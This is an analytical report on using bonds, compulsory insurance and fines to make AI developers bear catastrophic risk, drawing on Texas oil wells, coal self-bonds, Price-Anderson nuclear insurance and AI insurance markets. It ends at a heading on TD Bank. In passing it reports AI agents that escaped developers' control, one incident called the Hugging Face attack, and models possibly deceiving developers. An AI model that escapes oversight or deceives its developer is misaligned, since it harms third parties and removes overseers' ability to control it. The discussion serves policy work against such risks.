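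Boomhower estimates that the rule drove out an extra 5% to 7% of all operators in that year, nearly all of them small. Exits did not jump in neighboring Louisiana. The low exit rates in 2003 suggest that some of these operators would have left soon anyway, although rising oil prices also kept companies in business.

Operators that left the industry had been abandoning about 16 wells a month. Once departing operators had bonds, the number fell to about 3. The number of orphan wells per lease they had operated also fell by about 70%, so the drop wasn't only because fewer operators were leaving. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well causes roughly $120,000 in damage, which would make the improvement worth about $19 million a year. Most of that figure is estimated harm to groundwater, which rests on strong assumptions, according to the appendix.

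Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among the smallest 80% of operators, but barely changed among the largest. Blowouts, the kind of accident that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout result deserves much less weight because it comes from statewide totals, which can't show whether the newly bonded companies were responsible for the drop, and because the margin of error on the Louisiana comparison runs from about 5% to nearly 100%.

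### Better drillers or fewer bad ones?

According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, violations seem to have fallen partly because operators improved their practices and partly because those with the worst environmental records left the market. Many small operators also sold wells without closing down. In the year the bond rules changed, the smallest three-fifths of operators transferred about 13% of their best leases, compared with 4% in the surrounding years. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better records. Output from the smallest 80% of operators fell by about 5%, and some of the wells that shut probably did more harm than their oil was worth.

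A rough calculation suggests that exits probably don't explain the whole drop in violations. The rule pushed out about 7% of the smallest 80% of operators. For their departure alone to cut violations by a third, they would have needed about five times as many violations per lease as the average small operator. That's possible, but some of the improvement probably came from operators who stayed and wanted lower premiums.

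Which explanation is right matters little for deterrence, because bonds are partly meant to remove companies that can't pay for their own risks, but it matters a good deal when deciding whether to copy the policy. Texas had more than 8,000 operators and could lose several hundred without causing an oil shortage.

### Bonds that were too small

The Texas bonds worked on small operators partly because they were large relative to the cost of plugging the wells. Plugging a well in Texas cost around $5,600 at the time, so a $25,000 bond covered the full cost for an operator with four wells. An operator with 1,000 wells posted $250,000, or $250 a well. Costs have since risen, and a recent federal cleanup program spent an average of about $67,000 per well site.

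Federal bonds were worse. The government set the minimum bond for a lease on federal land at $10,000 in 1960 and left it unchanged for more than 60 years. Public Citizen, a campaign group, used a government estimate that bonds averaged $2,122 a well, which would cover about 6% of a $35,000 cleanup or about 1% of a $200,000 one. The group's *Fueling Failure* reports that the large oil and gas companies it examined, which went bankrupt between 2018 and 2020, had $281 million in bonds against what they estimated to be $1.6 billion of environmental liabilities.

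In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of a company's leases in a state. It also abolished the nationwide bond, which had let a company cover every federal well it owned for $150,000. The single-lease increase did little more than make up for inflation since 1960, and under the new statewide minimum a company with 100 wells in one state posts $5,000 per well. A separate 2024 rule would have required offshore companies to provide about $6.9 billion in additional guarantees, but the Interior Department announced in May 2025 that it would rewrite that rule. The onshore minimums were still law late that year but were under political attack.

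Small bonds also leave companies with a reason to pass old wells to financially weaker ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to end up with low-revenue companies. Wells that change hands keep producing similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

American coal companies must restore the land they mine and post a bond to cover the cost. Federal law let states accept a "self-bond" from a company that passed a test of financial strength. A self-bond is the company's own promise to pay, with no money or surety behind it, so it is worth least when the company fails and the state has to restore the land.

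Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy that April. Together they held roughly $2.4 billion in self-bonds. Malone and Winslow (2018) conclude from the three bankruptcies, in *Financial Assurance*, that self-bonding no longer works.

Wyoming had anticipated the problem but could do little about it. In May 2015 it told Alpha that the company no longer qualified for self-bonding and had 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds with conventional bonds. Alpha couldn't afford them and went bankrupt. The state settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million so that the mines could keep running. All three companies eventually emerged from bankruptcy and replaced their self-bonds. The public avoided most of the cost because coal recovered enough for somebody to want the mines.

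The Bureau of Land Management stopped accepting corporate guarantees from metal mines in January 2001, after companies that had used them went bankrupt. Regulators would be tempted to accept such guarantees from AI developers in place of bonds, since a developer worth a trillion dollars would pass any test of financial strength until it had an accident.

### Bonds for risks nobody has seen before

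A regulator can look up what it costs to plug a well. For a new activity with no record from which to calculate the odds of harm, Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, proposes setting the bond at the worst loss that people find believable, plus the expected cost of the familiar risks, and revising the sum as evidence comes in.

A company has to keep this money on deposit and loses the interest on it, so a bond of W at interest rate r costs r × W a year. At 5%, a $1 billion bond costs $50 million a year. The company can lower this cost by paying for research that shows the worst case is less bad than feared, and it should keep spending on research until another dollar saves only a dollar of interest. If the bond costs more than the activity would earn, the company waits and does more research. The regulator can spend the interest on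 its own studies.

This idea is attractive for AI because it makes the company that creates the uncertainty responsible for reducing it. Perrings concedes that research the company funds will tend to understate the danger, so the regulator would need outside evaluators. The method also depends on the worst outcome people find believable. For some serious people that is human extinction, which no bond can cover.

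Bonds have other problems that economists first noticed in employment. An employer could, in theory, discourage shirking by requiring workers to post a deposit, but workers seldom have the cash and have good reason to fear that the employer will invent an excuse to keep it. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy 1991; journal version 1993) applies this research to pollution and identifies three limits: moral hazard, shortage of ready money and legal restrictions. The moral hazard includes the regulator's, since an agency that keeps forfeited bonds has an incentive to find breaches. A court or independent panel should therefore settle disputes, and the money should go to victims or cleanup. Wyoming's experience suggests that the temptation to be lenient is at least as strong, because a regulator may not want to put a struggling employer out of business.

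Tying up money in bonds is also costly. If a surety charges more than the risk a company creates, a bond requirement can keep out a company that would have operated safely. Still, Boyd (2002) reviewed the American rules in *Financial responsibility for environmental obligations* and found that, despite their faults, they significantly improve deterrence and the recovery of cleanup costs.

### A $20 billion bond for an AI developer

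In the running example, a developer will pay $20 million a year to halve the risk of a $50 billion catastrophe only if it has at least $20 billion at stake. The $10 billion developer has too little to lose, so in principle a $20 billion bond would give it the incentive it lacks.

The developer can't post $20 billion in cash, so it would need a surety. After a catastrophe, the surety would pay $20 billion, recover $10 billion from the developer and lose the other $10 billion. The precaution removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of this each year, which saves the surety an expected $10 million. If the surety passes all of that on in a lower premium, the developer saves $10 million on the premium and $10 million on its own expected loss, for a total of $20 million, exactly the cost of the precaution. If the surety can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, the premium won't fall and the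 developer will skip the precaution. The bond therefore works only as well as the surety can observe the developer, as is also true of insurance.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. The table assumes that tying up money costs a developer 5% a year.

| What the bond covers | Size | Yearly cost of lodging it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole harm | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| The stake needed for the precaution | $20 billion | $1 billion |
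| The duty to take the precaution | $40 million | $2 million |

A $20 billion cash bond would cost the developer $1 billion a year in forgone interest to secure a precaution that prevents $50 million of expected harm. Some of that $1 billion is a transfer, since somebody else earns the interest, but the developer would still have to pay it. A bond's cost depends on its size, while its benefit also depends on how likely the harm is. An unplugged well is a small loss that will very probably happen if nobody acts, so a bond against it is cheap for the protection it gives. A rare catastrophe is close to the worst case for a bond, because the bond has to be large and the harm it guards against is unlikely.

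The bond would also add the least deterrence for the developers most able to post it. Anthropic could have set aside $20 billion in mid-2026, but its shareholders already have far more than that to lose. For such a company, the bond would mainly benefit victims, because computing suppliers and other creditors, who might otherwise take most of the company's remaining assets, couldn't claim the money.

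Bonding a specific duty is much more practical. If a developer gains $20 million by skipping required tests and has an even chance of being caught, deterring it takes a $40 million bond. Posting that bond in cash costs $2 million a year, and using a surety probably costs less. A $40 million fine would deter a solvent developer just as well, so in that case the bond adds little except faster collection, because the state already holds the money.

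The bond adds more where a duty may outlast the company. A bankrupt laboratory would still have models that somebody must guard against theft, logs that investigators need and perhaps agents running uncontrolled on other people's computers. Of all the work in AI, these jobs are most like plugging a well. They are predictable, a regulator could get quotes for them, and a company with no future has little reason to do them. A bond for incident response could pay outside specialists to start work the same day, without waiting for a bankruptcy judge.

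A duty also has to be clear enough that someone can tell whether the developer has met it. A deadline for completing an independent audit meets this standard. A promise to apply safeguards when a model shows "long-range autonomy" was vague enough to lead to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which would have been fiercer if the attorney general had been holding $40 million of OpenAI's money.

### Catastrophe bonds and other proposals

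The most developed AI proposal uses "bond" in a different sense. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil (2026) suggest that developers issue catastrophe bonds like those that insurers use for hurricanes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a regular "coupon", similar to an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the entity would use some or all of the money to pay for the harm, and the investors would lose that amount. Regulators could require minimum coverage as a condition of a license.

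Here the investors have money at stake and the developer doesn't, so only the coupon can deter the developer. Suppose investors provide $20 billion of coverage and demand twice their expected loss. The coupon includes $80 million a year for the risk without the precaution and $40 million with it, so the developer can cut its coupon by $40 million by spending $20 million on the precaution. This doesn't require the developer to own $20 billion, but investors would have to know that the precaution works and that the developer has taken it. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* points out that insurers and bond investors estimate risk from past losses, and frontier AI has very few. If investors can't tell a careful laboratory from a careless one, they will charge both the same.

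Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a similar instrument for present-day systems, with yields that rise as a system becomes more harmful or less predictable. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes an arrangement closer to a Texas bond, but for ordinary transactions. A customer's payment to an AI agent would sit in escrow until the agent finished the job, with collateral and optional underwriting to cover mistakes. This would protect a customer whose agent botched a purchase, but not third parties harmed by the agent.

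### Do bonds favor the largest companies?

Bond requirements are harder on small companies than on large ones. In the year of the Texas rule, the smallest oil well operators were four times as likely to leave as the largest. An AI company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, could afford $2 million a year for a $40 million bond. A $20 billion bond would equal 40 years of that company's revenue, but about ten weeks of Alphabet's profit.

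This objection is weaker if the small company's model is just as dangerous as a large company's, since without a bond the public would be subsidizing a risk that the company can't pay for. But the Texas rule improved matters partly because production moved to larger companies with better records. The largest AI developers have no such record, and one of them, OpenAI, repeatedly lost control of its agents. Driving out smaller rivals would also leave only a handful of AI developers, whereas Texas still had thousands of oil companies, and it might not make AI safer.

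A regulator could avoid most of this by requiring bonds only for specific duties and scaling the amount to the model's danger, so that a small developer with a modest model would post very little. It should not let the richest developers guarantee themselves, even though that would be an easier concession.

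## Nuclear power and compulsory insurance

A $20 billion cash bond would cost an AI developer $1 billion a year because the developer would have to set the money aside. Insurance can be much cheaper because the buyer pays only a premium, and the insurer can use the same reserves to back many policies, provided the policies don't all come due at once. American nuclear plants have had to carry insurance against accidents since 1957, and several people have proposed a similar rule for AI.

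### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage companies to build reactors, which private insurers would not fully cover. The act caps the industry's liability to the public for a single accident and divides that sum into layers. The figures in the table come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

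| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | $500 million |
| Charge after an accident | Every reactor's owner, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | Every reactor's owner, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set sum |

Plant owners buy the first layer in advance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that is the only seller. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site. The $500 million is a lifetime limit for each site, according to American Nuclear Insurers, so each payout reduces the coverage left for later claims.

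Owners pay nothing for the second layer until an accident uses up the first. They then share the excess equally across all reactors of at least 100 megawatts, wherever the accident happened (Congressional Research Service, 2025). After a $10 billion accident, the insurers would pay $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme (including one at San Onofre, California, that shut down in 1992) would pay $100 million per reactor. The act limits yearly payments to about $25 million per reactor, so the full charge could take more than six years to collect.

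Together, the layers provide a little over $16 billion. If damages exceed that amount, Congress has promised only to consider further relief. In 2024 it extended the act to the end of 2065.

The second layer has never paid out. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Cleaning up the reactor cost around $1 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, later required each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for cleanup.

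The layers compensate victims much better than they punish a careless operator. If a company with one reactor and $5 billion in assets caused a $10 billion accident, ordinary liability would take everything it had. Under Price-Anderson, it would owe the same $100 million as the owner of a well-run reactor elsewhere. The law therefore relies on other pressures to keep operators careful, including NRC oversight, the prospect of losing an expensive plant, and pressure from competitors who would have to share the cost.

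### Premiums that reward care

In the running example, a developer can spend $20 million a year to halve the chance of a $50 billion harm. A fair premium for full cover equals the expected loss, which is $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. If the insurer can see the precaution, the developer saves $50 million a year in premiums by spending $20 million. Even a developer with only $10 billion in assets will take the precaution, because it owes the premium every year whether or not the harm occurs.

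If the insurer can't see whether the developer has taken the precaution, it charges $100 million either way. A developer rich enough to pay the whole $50 billion would have taken the precaution without insurance, but now has no financial reason to. The insurer can prevent this policyholder moral hazard even with imperfect information, because a discount of just over $20 million, or 40% of the true reduction in expected loss, is enough.

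Insurance can also correct for overconfidence, because a developer that underestimates the danger still has to pay the premium the insurer sets. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks this matters a great deal for AI because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often whoever overvalued the prize. Insurers tend to charge extra for uncertain risks, probably to avoid underestimating them too.

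The best evidence that premiums can prevent accidents comes from gas stations. American law requires the owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks, and many states set up public funds that charged careful and careless owners much the same. Michigan ended its fund in the 1990s, and owners turned to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. But an insurer can learn a lot from a tank's age and construction and has thousands of past leaks to study, and it has neither advantage with a frontier AI model.

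### What is the liability cap worth?

The nuclear industry doesn't have to insure against damage above roughly $16 billion. Victims or taxpayers bear that risk, so its expected cost is a subsidy to the industry. Estimates of its size vary enormously:

- Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) put it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules then in force.
- Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected a flaw in that calculation and arrived at about $2.3 million.
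- The Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated about $600,000.

The estimates differ so much mainly because nobody knows the odds of a very bad accident. Suppose the worst accident would cost $200 billion, of which $184 billion is above the cap. If a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident each year, its annual subsidy is $184,000. If the chance is one in 10,000, the subsidy is $18.4 million. Engineers' models of modern American plants tend to give odds nearer one in a million. The worldwide record is roughly one in 10,000, with two disasters on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. Both figures are defensible. The Chernobyl reactor had a design that no American utility uses, which supports the lower odds, but engineers' models can overlook hazards, such as the height of a tsunami.

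The answer also depends on what would happen without a cap. Japan sets no limit on an operator's liability, but Fukushima's owner, Tokyo Electric, couldn't pay the compensation, which has come to well over $60 billion, and the government had to rescue it. Because companies can go bankrupt, abolishing the cap would leave much of the apparent subsidy in place unless operators also had to buy more insurance.

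### Inspectors from inside the industry

Premiums probably explain little of the American nuclear industry's safety record. An average site that halved its premium would save about $750,000 a year, less than a large reactor can lose in one day offline. The inspections that come with the insurance may matter more. American Nuclear Insurers sends specialized engineers to plants and shares their reports and recommendations with the owners, according to Trout.

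The industry also inspects itself. After Three Mile Island, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which visits plants, rates them and circulates lessons from mishaps. Utilities must belong to INPO to get insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that they own. INPO can't issue fines, but it can embarrass managers in front of the people who can dismiss them. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's history of the institute, describes a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings and INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs afterwards.

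That utility was Philadelphia Electric, whose Peach Bottom plant the NRC had already shut down because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's letter might have had much less effect if the plant had still been earning money. INPO's effect on the whole industry is also hard to separate from the NRC's. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. But the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, just as INPO was starting work, and every operating utility joined INPO, which left no comparison group.

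Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing plants just before and after INPO visits, or by studying hazards that INPO checks and the NRC does not. They would also have to account for the ordinary profit motive. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety did not get worse, and may have improved, when utilities sold reactors to companies that kept more of the profit from running them. Safety problems also tend to stop a reactor from producing electricity, but an AI developer whose agents escape during a test can usually keep selling its other models.

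INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had been growing for years while INPO and the NRC repeatedly inspected the plant.

### A nuclear-style law for AI

Trout proposes special rules for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for the harm. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not its suppliers or customers. That reduces litigation and stops insurers from covering the same disaster under dozens of policies. The law would also cap liability and require developers to insure against it.

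Trout defends the cap, even though it appears to favor the industry. He argues that bankruptcy already caps liability and that a legal cap far above a developer's assets, backed by insurance, would be an improvement. He suggests that a limit much higher than about $200 billion would make developers do less but not make them more careful. This is a weak objection to a higher limit, because developers should do less if a model's expected harm exceeds its value.

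A more practical problem is that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company, a tenth of that cap. Someone else, probably the government, would have to provide the rest.

Under the proposal, an insurer could raise a developer's premium after a near miss such as the Hugging Face attack, even though the damages would be small. Trout does not spell out this advantage. If the attack convinced the insurer that the developer's yearly chance of causing a $50 billion harm was 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000, the fair premium would rise by $50 million a year. This resembles Weil's plan to charge for the risk that small accidents reveal, but it doesn't need a jury or punitive damages.

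Trout wants the government to act as insurer of last resort for uninsurable harms, including human extinction. Developers above a certain size would pay a risk-based fee for each training run, so the government would collect the money before any disaster.

Nuclear power again provides a discouraging precedent. Before utilities took over the second layer, the government covered it for a fee that depended only on a plant's power output. Trout points out that this fee could reward an operator for building a smaller plant but not for running it more safely. The fee he proposes would depend on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so it could have the same fault unless it also reflected each developer's safeguards. He mentions individualized fees but doesn't explain in detail how experts would learn enough about each company to set them.

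The risk estimates would come from regular surveys of experts, including the developers, with payments to encourage honest answers. Under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. In a simplified version, the score for an answer is

log(actual share giving the answer / predicted share giving it)

If experts predicted that 15% would choose "1 in 1,000" and 30% do, those who chose it earn a bonus. The method works because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest answer has the best chance of being surprisingly popular. But the score measures popularity, not accuracy, so if most experts share a blind spot, they will earn bonuses for it. Developers would also have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

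The fees would help pay for safety research. The government would add money according to how many developers supported a project. To set a project's total funding, the formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum. If one developer gives $100 million, the project gets no public money. If four developers give $25 million each, the project gets $400 million, of which the government pays $300 million. Developers could abuse this by agreeing to fund each other's projects, so the program would need rules against collusion.

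### When insurers reduce harm

In a December 2025 paper, Trout tries to identify when insurance makes an industry safer. He works for Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. Under his test, something must already be making companies too careless, and insurers must prevent more losses than their cover encourages.

He thinks insurers can do more when accidents hurt strangers than when they hurt customers, because customers can take their business elsewhere. He also expects insurance to do more about rare disasters than about small, frequent accidents. Managers who change jobs every few years can ignore a disaster that will probably happen after they leave, but they have to pay premiums while they are still there. Regulators also make insurers plan for bad years. European insurers, for example, must hold enough money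 to survive a year of foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence.

In Trout's view, frontier AI satisfies the first part of the test mainly because of competition, overconfidence and the cost of safety research, and less because developers couldn't pay. The second part depends on how insurance is organized. He recommends requiring a few large developers to insure only against catastrophic risks, through one specialized insurer, preferably a mutual that they own. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive leaves the risk within the company, as the coal companies' self-bonds did.

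A single insurer could fund research without helping rivals, and developers could not shop around for the most lenient insurer. But it would face little competitive pressure to do its job well. A mutual whose members were all frontier developers might well share their optimism, or agree not to look too closely at practices they all followed. INPO was backed by the NRC, and an AI mutual would likewise need a regulator that could inspect its work and reject its standards.

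### Why skeptics doubt insurers

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers reduce harm less often than enthusiasts suppose. Inspecting policyholders and working out how accidents happen are both expensive. If an insurer pays for safety research or draws up a good safety code, competitors may copy it. The insurer may also annoy customers or face lawsuits over bad advice. Insurers can often make money more easily by predicting losses than by preventing them, since they can't collect premiums for a risk that no longer exists.

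There is evidence for this from driving. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory, and concluded in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004) that wider insurance coverage led to more deaths. This is worrying for AI because it happened even though car insurers have plenty of data and drivers have their own safety at stake. But an AI insurer with five customers could afford to place staff at each one, which a car insurer can't do with every driver.

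Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses research by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that found cyber insurers had largely failed as regulators. The insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks.

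Trout argues that these obstacles mostly come from competition between insurers, which would disappear if they had to pool their money to cover catastrophes. Pooling would address the price wars but not the difficulty of checking what a policyholder does. Nuclear engineers know fairly well what makes a reactor safe, but nobody can yet inspect a frontier model and say with similar confidence whether it would deceive its developer.

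CSIS also thinks the nuclear comparison has limits. There are about a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. This is a strong objection to using a copy of Price-Anderson to insure every business that uses AI, but a weaker objection to requiring the developers themselves to carry insurance. Frontier developers are few, and accidents during their internal tests, such as the Hugging Face attack, start in one place with one company responsible.

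### What AI companies can buy

In 2025 and 2026, insurers mostly moved away from covering AI risks. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes injury and property damage from coverage for products and completed work.

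The exclusions became available in January 2026, and more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would remove coverage for a claim even if the plaintiff only alleged that AI was used. Insurers don't always use the exclusions they obtain, and AIG said it had no plans to. But in July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

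John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Ordinary American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but Price-Anderson provides replacement coverage, and nothing of that size exists for AI. Even without the new exclusions, Trout notes, policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which rules out coverage for many of the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address.

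Specialist insurers offer some cover. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay if an AI system performs worse than promised. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million for errors, poor performance and regulatory violations, and Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. OpenAI has the largest reported cover of any developer, at up to $300 million, though Semafor reported that sources disagreed about the figure. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

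These sums are far too small to influence how a developer handles catastrophic risk. The next table shows how much the precaution in the running example would lower a fair premium if each policy paid the first part of a $50 billion loss and the insurer could see whether the developer had taken the precaution.

| Cover | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
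| $50 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $300 million | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $20 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $50 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

A developer that bought $300 million of cover would save $300,000 by spending $20 million. With $20 billion of cover, the saving would equal the cost. A developer with $10 billion of its own at stake would need only $10 billion of cover to break even, because its own expected loss would fall too. A useful mandate would therefore have to require more than 30 times as much cover as the largest policy any developer is known to have.

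Legislatures have required insurance for some narrower uses of AI. California makes companies that test or sell self-driving cars show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or their own funds. Neither California's frontier AI law, SB 53, nor New York's RAISE Act has such a requirement. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the European Commission left it out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called for governments to require liability insurance for AI as they do for nuclear power.

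### Losses that arrive together

Insurers hesitate to cover AI partly because many customers could have the same accident at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in a year. The insurer expects ten claims, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, more than 25 claims is extremely unlikely, so a reserve of $250 million would almost certainly cover them. If all 1,000 companies instead rely on one AI model with a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $10 billion.

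The insurer now needs access to $10 billion. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that sum at risk, the insurer has to collect another $500 million in premiums, which raises the price for each customer from $100,000 to $600,000. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused many losses at once on a smaller scale, when it crashed millions of computers around the world on the same day.

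Price-Anderson avoids the cost of holding so much capital by collecting most of the money after the accident. Six large AI developers could match the nuclear industry's $15 billion in the same way by promising $2.5 billion each, and every developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals. Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes a related arrangement in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), under which developers would jointly cover catastrophic damage that the responsible company couldn't pay for. The danger is that an accident would hurt the other developers just when they had to pay. Japan took all its reactors out of service in the years after Fukushima, including those whose operators had done nothing wrong.

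Insurers also lack data. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Such records may help insurers price copyright claims, but they contain almost nothing about catastrophes. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, judged in 2025 that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability, partly because companies know far more about their own use of AI than insurers do. This gap is wider when developers release models only to selected customers, because insurers can't examine them.

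Insurers can partly make up for missing data by working through how an accident might unfold, as nuclear insurers do. AI Frontiers published a proposal for the US government to have insurers do this for AI. A federal terrorism program already gives insurers detailed scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing platforms, and asks what their total losses would be. Insurers would learn how much money an AI disaster might require, but they would learn much less about its probability, which a premium depends on most.

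### Can a company insure itself against a fine?

A fine has no effect on a company's behavior if an insurer pays it and charges everyone the same premium. Section 533.5 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying a company's fines, restitution or defense costs when the attorney general sues it under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI will therefore have to pay its own lawyers and any fine in Bonta's suit.

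It is less clear whether insurance can cover fines under SB 53. Section 533.5 applies to criminal cases and two consumer protection laws, and SB 53 falls into neither category. A different section bars insurers from covering willful acts. That would probably rule out cover for a developer that deliberately broke its framework, but perhaps not for one that carelessly filed a report late. Elsewhere, some insurers advertise cover for breaches of AI rules. AXA XL's policy for companies that build or deploy their own generative models includes violations of the European Union's AI Act, according to CSIS, although national law may still stop the insurer from paying the fine.

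How a payment is labeled matters a great deal in these disputes. In 2021, New York's highest court ruled that a $140 million payment Bear Stearns had made to federal regulators was not a penalty, so insurers could not refuse to cover it on that ground. The regulators had described the payment as surrendered profits, and it was based mostly on what the firm's customers had gained. A developer that settles with an attorney general will have a strong reason to label as much of the payment as possible as compensation.

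Courts in California and New York also refuse to let insurers pay punitive damages, while many other states allow it. This complicates Weil's proposal, which combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance. If the insurer can't pay the punitive damages for a small accident, a developer with few assets could again owe more than it has. If the insurer can pay, it has a reason to prevent the accident, but the developer pays for them only through its premium.

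Fines covered by insurance could in theory still deter violations if insurers charged more to developers that break the rules. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by skipping required tests and has an even chance of a $40 million fine. An insurer that knew about the missing tests would charge $20 million to cover the fine, so the developer would gain nothing. But the insurer would have to find the breach the regulator is looking for, and would have no reason to report it. A legislature that adopts compulsory insurance for AI should limit it to compensation for victims and make developers pay their own fines.

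## TD Bank, Wells Fargo and limits on growth

American regulators can fine a bank for every day it breaks the law. They can also stop it from growing, as they did with Wells Fargo in 2018 and TD Bank's American business in 2024. Both banks had already paid fines that failed to fix their problems.

### Three tiers of daily fines

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its maximum fines rise with the bank's fault.

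| Tier | Conduct | Maximum per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | Any violation | $12,567 |
| Second | A violation or reckless practice that forms a pattern, brings a gain or risks more than a minimal loss | $62,829 |
| Third | A knowing violation that knowingly or recklessly causes a substantial loss or gain | $2,513,215, or 1% of the bank's assets if that is less |

The OCC set these sums in 2025. They still apply because a government shutdown left no price data for the 2026 inflation adjustment, according to the White House budget office's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

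The top tier's link to assets protects small banks but does not raise fines for large ones. A bank with about $250 million in assets already faces the full $2.5 million a day, the same maximum as a bank a thousand times larger.

Daily fines become large only when a violation lasts for years or a bank commits several at once. The OCC (2024) fined TD $450 million after finding a pattern of violations, recklessness and more than minimal losses, which are terms used to define the second tier. The Federal Register lists that tier's 2024 maximum as $61,238 a day, so a single continuous violation would take about 20 years to reach $450 million. If the OCC used the second tier, it must have counted several violations for each day.

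### How TD's fine reached $3 billion

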